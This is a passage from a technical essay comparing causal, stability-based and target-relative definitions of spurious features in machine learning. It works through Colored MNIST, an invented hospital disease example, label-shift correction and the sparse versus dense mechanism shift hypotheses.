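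The 16 tasks test whether shifts that make causal features worthwhile are common in data of this kind, and in these tasks they weren't. The results can't refute the theoretical guarantee, since a worse intervention is always possible. The tasks also aren't a random sample. Researchers built the benchmark by splitting existing surveys and records, so the features usually mean the same thing on both sides of the split. Changes in how people record data may be more dangerous. Nastl and Hardt cite a hospital that changed its clinical information system in 2008, after which models trained on the raw records became much less accurate. Models that used broader clinical concepts, which combine different measurements of the same quantity, remained surprisingly accurate.

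They also cite a case where the target involves a real intervention. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were at low enough risk to be treated at home. In the hospital data, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A model that learned this pattern would classify asthma patients as low risk, and sending them home would remove the treatment that had protected them. Restricting the model to causal features wouldn't solve this, since asthma did affect survival in those hospitals through the treatment. The developer needs to know how asthma affected survival and which part of that process the new policy would remove.

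Nastl and Hardt suggest a reason why using all features often works. They write that if each environment is a positive reweighting of the others, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, so that some kinds of people are more common in one place but the probability of each label given the features stays the same. It can fail if the weights also depend on the label, as in Colored MNIST. Every combination of shape, colour and label occurs in each of its environments, so they are positive reweightings of each other, but the best prediction for a green digit from 5 to 9 is 0 in training and 1 in the test.

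### Using an unstable feature on purpose

The reversal in Colored MNIST also suggests a different approach, since a model adjusted for it could use colour to predict better. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood and colleagues (2023) keep unstable features and adapt them to the target using unlabelled target examples. According to Reddy and colleagues' summary of the result, unstable features can improve accuracy if they carry information about the label and are independent of the stable features given the label.

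A calculation with the coloured digits shows why labels aren't needed. Shape matches the label with probability $a = 0.75$ in every environment, which we can learn in training. Colour matches it with an unknown probability $c$ in the target. Without any labels, we can still count how often colour and shape agree, meaning that a 5–9 is red or a 0–4 is green. If the two are independent given the label, the share of agreement is $s = ac + (1-a)(1-c)$, and therefore

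$$c = \frac{s - (1-a)}{2a - 1}$$

In the test environment, colour and shape agree in 30% of pictures, which gives $c = 0.10$. Colour is therefore wrong 90% of the time there, so we can reverse the rule and answer 1 for green and 0 for red. The reversed rule is right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for shape alone and 10% for the colour rule from training. Colour is still spurious in the stability sense, but it does no harm after this correction.

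The calculation depends heavily on the independence condition. If a digit's shape affected its colour directly, the two could often agree for reasons unrelated to the label, and the estimate of $c$ would be wrong. The condition is doubtful in survey data, because features such as education and employer insurance are probably related even among people with the same income. The method also requires a feature that is known to be stable, and the 16 tasks give little reason to expect a list of causes to supply one. Reddy and colleagues report that ordinary training remained competitive with Eastwood and colleagues' method on a medical dataset that was not built for this problem.

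## A disease model on which the definitions disagree

In real records, it is hard to establish which features are causes and which relations are stable. The definitions are easier to compare in an invented example, where we know both. The numbers here are made up, and the hospitals are not the ones in the X-ray example.

Half of the patients at hospitals A and B have a certain disease, and a model has to use three yes-or-no cues to predict who has it.

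Exposure to an infection causes the disease, and half of the patients have been exposed. At A, 80% of exposed patients and 20% of the others are sick. At B, where patients have had a vaccine, the figures are 60% and 40%. (The vaccine explains only the lower figure for exposed patients. B must also have some other source of the disease, which keeps the overall rate at 50%.)

The disease causes a symptom, which 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones have at every hospital.

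The third cue is a mark that a scanner prints on its scans. Staff tend to send patients to this scanner when they suspect the disease. The mark appears on 90% of the scans of sick patients and 10% of those of healthy patients at A, and on 80% and 20% at B. A new hospital, where half of the patients are sick, as at A and B, assigns scanners at random, so the mark appears on half of the scans in each group.

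Suppose also that the three cues are unrelated to each other among sick patients and among healthy ones. For each cue, the table shows the share of patients who are sick, first among those with the cue and then among those without it.

| Cue | Hospital A | Hospital B | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 80%, 20% | 60%, 40% | unknown |
| Symptom | 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% |
| Scan mark | 90%, 10% | 80%, 20% | 50%, 50% |

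The mark is the best single cue at A, just as colour was a better cue than shape in coloured digits when the flip rate was low enough. The definitions give these results for a model trained at A.

| Cue | Causal sense | Stability sense (A and B) | Relative to A | Relative to the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | not spurious | spurious | not spurious | depends on its effect there |
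| Symptom | spurious | not spurious | not spurious | not spurious |
| Scan mark | spurious | spurious | not spurious | spurious |

No two columns are the same. Exposure causes the disease, but its relation to the disease is unstable. The symptom has a stable relation to the disease but does not cause it. The mark does not cause the disease or have a stable relation to it, but anyone who will use the model only at A should keep the mark as a feature.

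To decide whether exposure is spurious relative to the new hospital, we need an assumption about how dangerous it is there, even if we know that it is a cause at A and B. Exposure isn't spurious if it is as dangerous there as at A or B, but it is spurious if a better vaccine has made it harmless.

The causal column uses the "not a cause" reading. Under the "no causal link" reading, none of the three cues is spurious, because the disease causes the symptom and, through the staff's suspicions, the mark. *Probing the Probes* (2025), a paper on detecting concepts inside neural networks, calls a feature spuriously correlated with a concept if it predicts the concept but is not causally necessary for it. Under a strict reading of this definition, all three cues are spurious, including exposure, because some unexposed patients get the disease.

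A model can also combine the three cues. The best rule at A is a majority vote, which is right for 92.8% of patients, compared with 80% for the best rule without the mark. If exposure works at the new hospital as it does at A, the same vote is right for 80% of patients there. This matches the best rule for that hospital, so using the mark does not reduce accuracy. But it makes the model overconfident when exposure and symptom disagree, which happens for 32% of patients. The model then predicts what the mark indicates with 90% confidence and is right half the time. If exposure works as it does at B, the vote is right for only 70% of patients, while the symptom alone would be right for 80%.

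### When the disease becomes rarer

Now suppose that only 10% of patients at A have the disease, but it still produces the symptom in 80% of sick patients. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a patient with the symptom is sick falls from 80% to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 31\%$$

The stability definition requires $P(Y \mid B)$, the distribution of the label given the cue, to be the same in every environment. For the symptom, only $P(B \mid Y)$, the distribution of the cue given the label, is now the same in every environment. The symptom therefore becomes spurious in the stability sense, as the cloudy patch did in the pooled-hospital example.

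Exposure can show the reverse pattern. If only 10% of patients at A have been exposed and the risks stay at 80% and 20%, the same numbers appear in the other column.

| Change at hospital A | Share of patients with the cue who are sick | Share of sick patients with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Disease falls from 50% to 10% (cue: symptom) | 80% → 31% | 80% → 80% |
| Exposure falls from 50% to 10% (cue: exposure) | 80% → 80% | 80% → 31% |

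Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, connect the two kinds to the direction of prediction. They assume that the distribution of a cause and the mechanism that turns it into an effect contain no information about each other, so a change in one gives us no reason to think the other has changed. In causal prediction, the distribution of inputs can therefore change while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same (*covariate shift*). In anti-causal prediction, the distribution of labels can change while $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same (*label shift*).

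Mechanisms can still change under this assumption. The vaccine at B changes how exposure leads to disease, so $P(Y \mid X)$ is different there even in causal prediction.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a pneumonia model trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. The following January, the model flags 5% of patients. The true rate may be higher, because the model learned its probabilities when pneumonia was rare.

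Their method estimates the new rate without any new diagnoses. In the invented example, let $q$ be the unknown share of sick patients and $s$ the share with the symptom. Then

$$s = 0.8\,q + 0.2\,(1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{s-0.2}{0.6}$$

If 26% of patients have the symptom, the estimated disease rate is 10%, and Bayes' rule gives the corrected risk of 31%. Lipton and colleagues prove that such estimates approach the true rate as the data grow, if the shift affects only how common each label is and the model's outputs distinguish the labels in training. If the first condition fails, the estimate can be far off. For example, if 10% of patients have the disease but a wave of colds gives the symptom to 40% of patients without the disease instead of 20%, then 44% of all patients have the symptom, and the formula gives a disease rate of 40%.

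The correction works because the share of patients with the symptom depends on how common the disease is. Knowing the share of patients who have been exposed, however, doesn't help estimate how dangerous exposure is. Schölkopf and colleagues use this asymmetry to argue that extra unlabelled examples can help a model predict causes from effects, but not effects from causes.

The two versions of the target-relative definition also classify the symptom differently when only 10% of patients are sick. The symptom still adds information, so it isn't spurious by the original formula. But a model that still predicts "sick" whenever the symptom is present is right for only 80% of patients, while one that always predicts "healthy" is right for 90%. The symptom is therefore spurious relative to this target under the version that calls a cue spurious when the rule learned from it increases the model's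 errors. Using Bayes' rule to adjust the predictions to the 10% rate removes the extra errors without changing how the symptom ranks patients, which was already correct.

A definition could require both kinds of stability. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* comes close by requiring the distribution of the invariant features, and the distribution of the label given those features, to be the same in every environment. Together these fix the joint distribution of the features and the label, so the label can't become rarer and $P(X \mid Y)$ can't change. Exposure would then fail the requirement if fewer people were exposed in one environment than in another, even if the risks stayed constant.

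Both kinds can also hold without such a restriction if the cue determines the label. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that covariate shift and label shift can then occur together. If every sick patient and no healthy patient had the symptom, anyone with it would certainly have the disease, however rare the disease became.

### Tides and moonlight

Bell and Wang give a real example of a relation that is stable but not causal. Moonlight and tides are related because the moon's phase drives both. The difference between high and low tide is largest around new moon and full moon, when the sun and moon pull along the same line, and smallest around the half moons. A model for one harbour could therefore learn to predict large tides from a very bright or very dark moon, and small tides from a half-lit one. The relation should be the same next year, so moonlight is not spurious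 under the stability-based definition if the environments are years, or under the target-relative definition if the target is next year's tides.

Like the symptom, moonlight is useful for predicting its target but doesn't cause it. It is a more stable predictor than the symptom because the moon, the common cause of moonlight and the tides, spends about the same share of every month in each phase, whereas a disease can become five times rarer.

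The choice of environments still matters. If the environments are harbours, moonlight is spurious in the stability sense, because the same moonlight goes with tides of several metres in some harbours and almost none in others. How we measure the cue matters too. A light sensor would also pick up clouds and street lamps, so installing a lamp next to it could ruin the predictions without affecting the moon or the sea.

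### Conditions for agreement

Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, give a rule for determining from a causal graph whether a distribution is stable across environments. The *mechanism* of a variable is its distribution given its direct causes. We add the environment to the graph as an extra variable, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism changes. The distribution of the label given a cue then changes between environments if and only if an open path connects the environment to the label when we condition on the cue.

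Two mechanisms change between A and B, so the environment has arrows to the disease and to the mark. The first arrow leads directly to the label, and knowing a cue can't block it, so by this rule all three cues should be unstable, including the symptom.

The symptom is stable in the example only because the numbers for B violate *faithfulness*, the rule's assumption that effects don't cancel exactly. In B, the lower risk for exposed patients happens to balance the higher risk for the others. If B had the vaccine but no other source of the disease, the risks might be 60% and 20%. Then 40% of its patients would be sick, and a patient with the symptom would have a 73% chance of disease instead of 80%. In general, $P(Y \mid B)$ is stable for an effect of the label only if neither the frequency of the label nor the mechanism behind the effect changes.

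The definitions agree on a cue if it meets all the conditions in one column of this table.

| Definition | All three accept the cue if | All three reject the cue if |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | changing the cue changes the label | changing the cue doesn't change the label |
| Stability | the label given the cue is the same in every environment | the label given the cue differs between environments |
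| Target-relative | the cue still adds information in the target | the cue adds no information in the target |

In the disease example, only the mark at the new hospital meets all the conditions in a column. Exposure would meet all those in the first column if it mattered in the target, if the records included everything else that affects the disease, such as vaccination, and if we judged exposure together with those other causes. The symptom can't meet all the conditions in the first column because it isn't a cause. It could meet all those in the second only if it became useless in the target.

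The definitions therefore agree on a whole list of cues only if the list contains no useful effects of the label, the recorded causes are complete, and the links between the label and the other cues vary in training and disappear in the target. The cows and camels nearly meet these conditions if an annotator's view of the animal determines the label, which makes them a poor example for choosing between definitions.

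An unreliable link can look stable even across varied environments. According to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, environments can differ strongly in each spurious feature while some combination of those features stays almost unchanged.

The stability definition also agrees with a worst-case version of the target-relative one under two assumptions made by Ahuja and colleagues. The first is that the label's average and variance given some representation are the same in every possible target. The second is that, in at least one of those targets, the rest of the input doesn't help predict the label once the representation is known. For squared error, the best predictor based on the representation then has the lowest worst-case error of all predictors.

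Suppose exposure is harmless at the new hospital. The mark is useless there too, so only the symptom helps predict the disease. A rule that predicts an 80% chance of disease with the symptom and 20% without it has a mean squared error of 0.16 at all three hospitals, and no rule can have a lower error at the new one. The symptom rule therefore has the lowest possible worst-case error.

This argument fails if A and B are the only possible targets. A rule that combines the symptom with the mark, using B's percentages for both, has an error of about 0.12 at B and 0.09 at A. It makes fewer errors than the symptom rule at both hospitals, even though the mark is spurious in the stability sense.

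### Are non-causal relations the ones that shift?

Many researchers justify the causal definition by arguing that non-causal relations can be expected to break when conditions change, while causal ones survive. One basis for this expectation is the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis, which holds that small changes in a distribution tend to affect only a few of the mechanisms in the causal graph (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021, *Towards Causal Representation Learning*).

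Their example is the altitude and average temperature of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both countries, so $P(\text{temperature} \mid \text{altitude})$ should be nearly the same. But the stations are at different heights in the two countries, so $P(\text{altitude} \mid \text{temperature})$ will differ.

Perry and colleagues prove a general version of this for two variables, assuming faithfulness. If $X$ causes $Y$ and either $P(X)$ or $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, then $P(Y)$ and $P(X \mid Y)$ both change. They use this result to infer the direction of causation by counting how many distributions change under each candidate graph. If B had only the vaccine, the graph in which exposure causes disease would require one change between A and B, and the reverse graph would require two. With the original numbers, the share of sick patients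 is 50% at both hospitals, so each graph requires one change and the count doesn't distinguish them.

*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives an intuition for the asymmetry. If $X$ causes $Y$, changing $P(Y)$ while leaving $P(X \mid Y)$ alone takes contrived actions. At A, 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones have been exposed. To cut the disease rate to 10% without changing those shares, someone would have to reduce exposure from 50% to 26% and also reduce the risk of disease from 80% to 31% among the exposed and from 20% to 3% among the unexposed. This intuition applies to changes in the world, but a researcher can easily produce the same numbers in a dataset by selecting one sick patient for every nine healthy ones.

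These arguments show that a conditional distribution that runs against the causal arrows is fragile, but not that every cue that isn't a cause is fragile. $P(\text{disease} \mid \text{symptom})$ runs against the arrow, but it depends on the mechanism $P(\text{symptom} \mid \text{disease})$, which is as causal as the effect of exposure. The hypothesis gives no reason to expect either mechanism to change more often than the other.

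Sparsity doesn't single out the mark either. The example has four mechanisms, for exposure, disease, symptom and mark, and two change between A and B. This meets Perry and colleagues' formal condition for sparsity, which requires only that at least one mechanism changes and at least one doesn't. But one of the two is the effect of a cause. We expect the mark to be less reliable than the symptom because we know that hospitals change their procedures more readily than diseases change their symptoms.

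Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a model to recognise skin conditions using cases from 17 sites in two US states, then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups rose from about 1 percentage point to 13. In their simplified graph, age and sex affect the skin condition, and all three affect the images. They tested each part of the graph for changes between the US and Colombian data that its causes didn't explain, and found them in every part. The patients in Colombia were older, some conditions were more or less common among people of the same age and sex, and the images differed even after adjusting for age, sex and condition.

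This shift isn't sparse by the formal condition, but it looks sparser in more detail, because the sexes were well matched and only three of the 27 categories of skin condition differed significantly in frequency. With so few cases, some real differences may have gone undetected. One difference in the images, the number of photographs per case, resembles the scan mark. Among older women with the same type of skin condition, the typical case had three photographs in the United States and five in Colombia, though these figures come from only 61 and 18 cases.

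Whether a shift counts as sparse therefore depends on the choice of variables. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2021 paper, with an example in which moving one finger changes many pixels but only two causal variables, the positions of the finger and of a cube. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (2019) similarly predicts that changes will be small only in the right representation. This dependence makes the hypothesis that shifts are sparse hard to refute, because its defenders can always attribute a change in many variables to a poor choice of variables. Some models assume the hypothesis. For example, *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which analyses social surveys, uses a prior under which each mechanism has a small chance of changing in a new domain.

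Missing variables can also make causal relations shift, as vaccination does for the relation between exposure and disease. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) says that changes in the label given the features are common in tabular data because of missing variables and hidden confounders. It says that in image recognition the changes are mostly in the images, because people label pictures consistently. This is consistent with Nastl and Hardt's finding that restricting a model to causes didn't make it transfer better on income and health records.

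Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, propose the opposite of sparse shift. They suggest that many small, random changes often affect every part of a distribution, as when research teams follow the same protocol but each makes its own slight errors. Their model divides the distribution into many small pieces and makes each piece slightly more or less likely at random. The typical change in the average label among examples with a given cue is then proportional to

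$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid B=1)}{P(B=1)}}$$

This formula does not depend on causal direction. At hospital A, it gives $\sqrt{0.16/0.5} \approx 0.57$ for both exposure and the symptom, and $\sqrt{0.09/0.5} \approx 0.42$ for the mark. If all shifts were of this kind, the mark would be the most stable of the three cues simply because it is the best predictor.

Jeong and Rothenhäusler's evidence comes from gene activity in 44 human tissues, each treated as a separate dataset. For 1,000 random pairs of genes, they measured how strongly the two genes' activity varied together in each tissue. When they plotted the values from one tissue against those from another, the points sometimes lay close to a straight line. The line explained 71% of the variation for one pair of tissues but only 2% for another. They show that random dense shifts would produce such lines, and they know of no earlier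 model that would. But they didn't test whether any particular causal mechanism had changed, so this is only indirect evidence against sparse shift. A hospital could easily have both kinds of change. Replacing a scanner may alter one mechanism a lot, while gradual changes in the patients and staff alter all of them a little.
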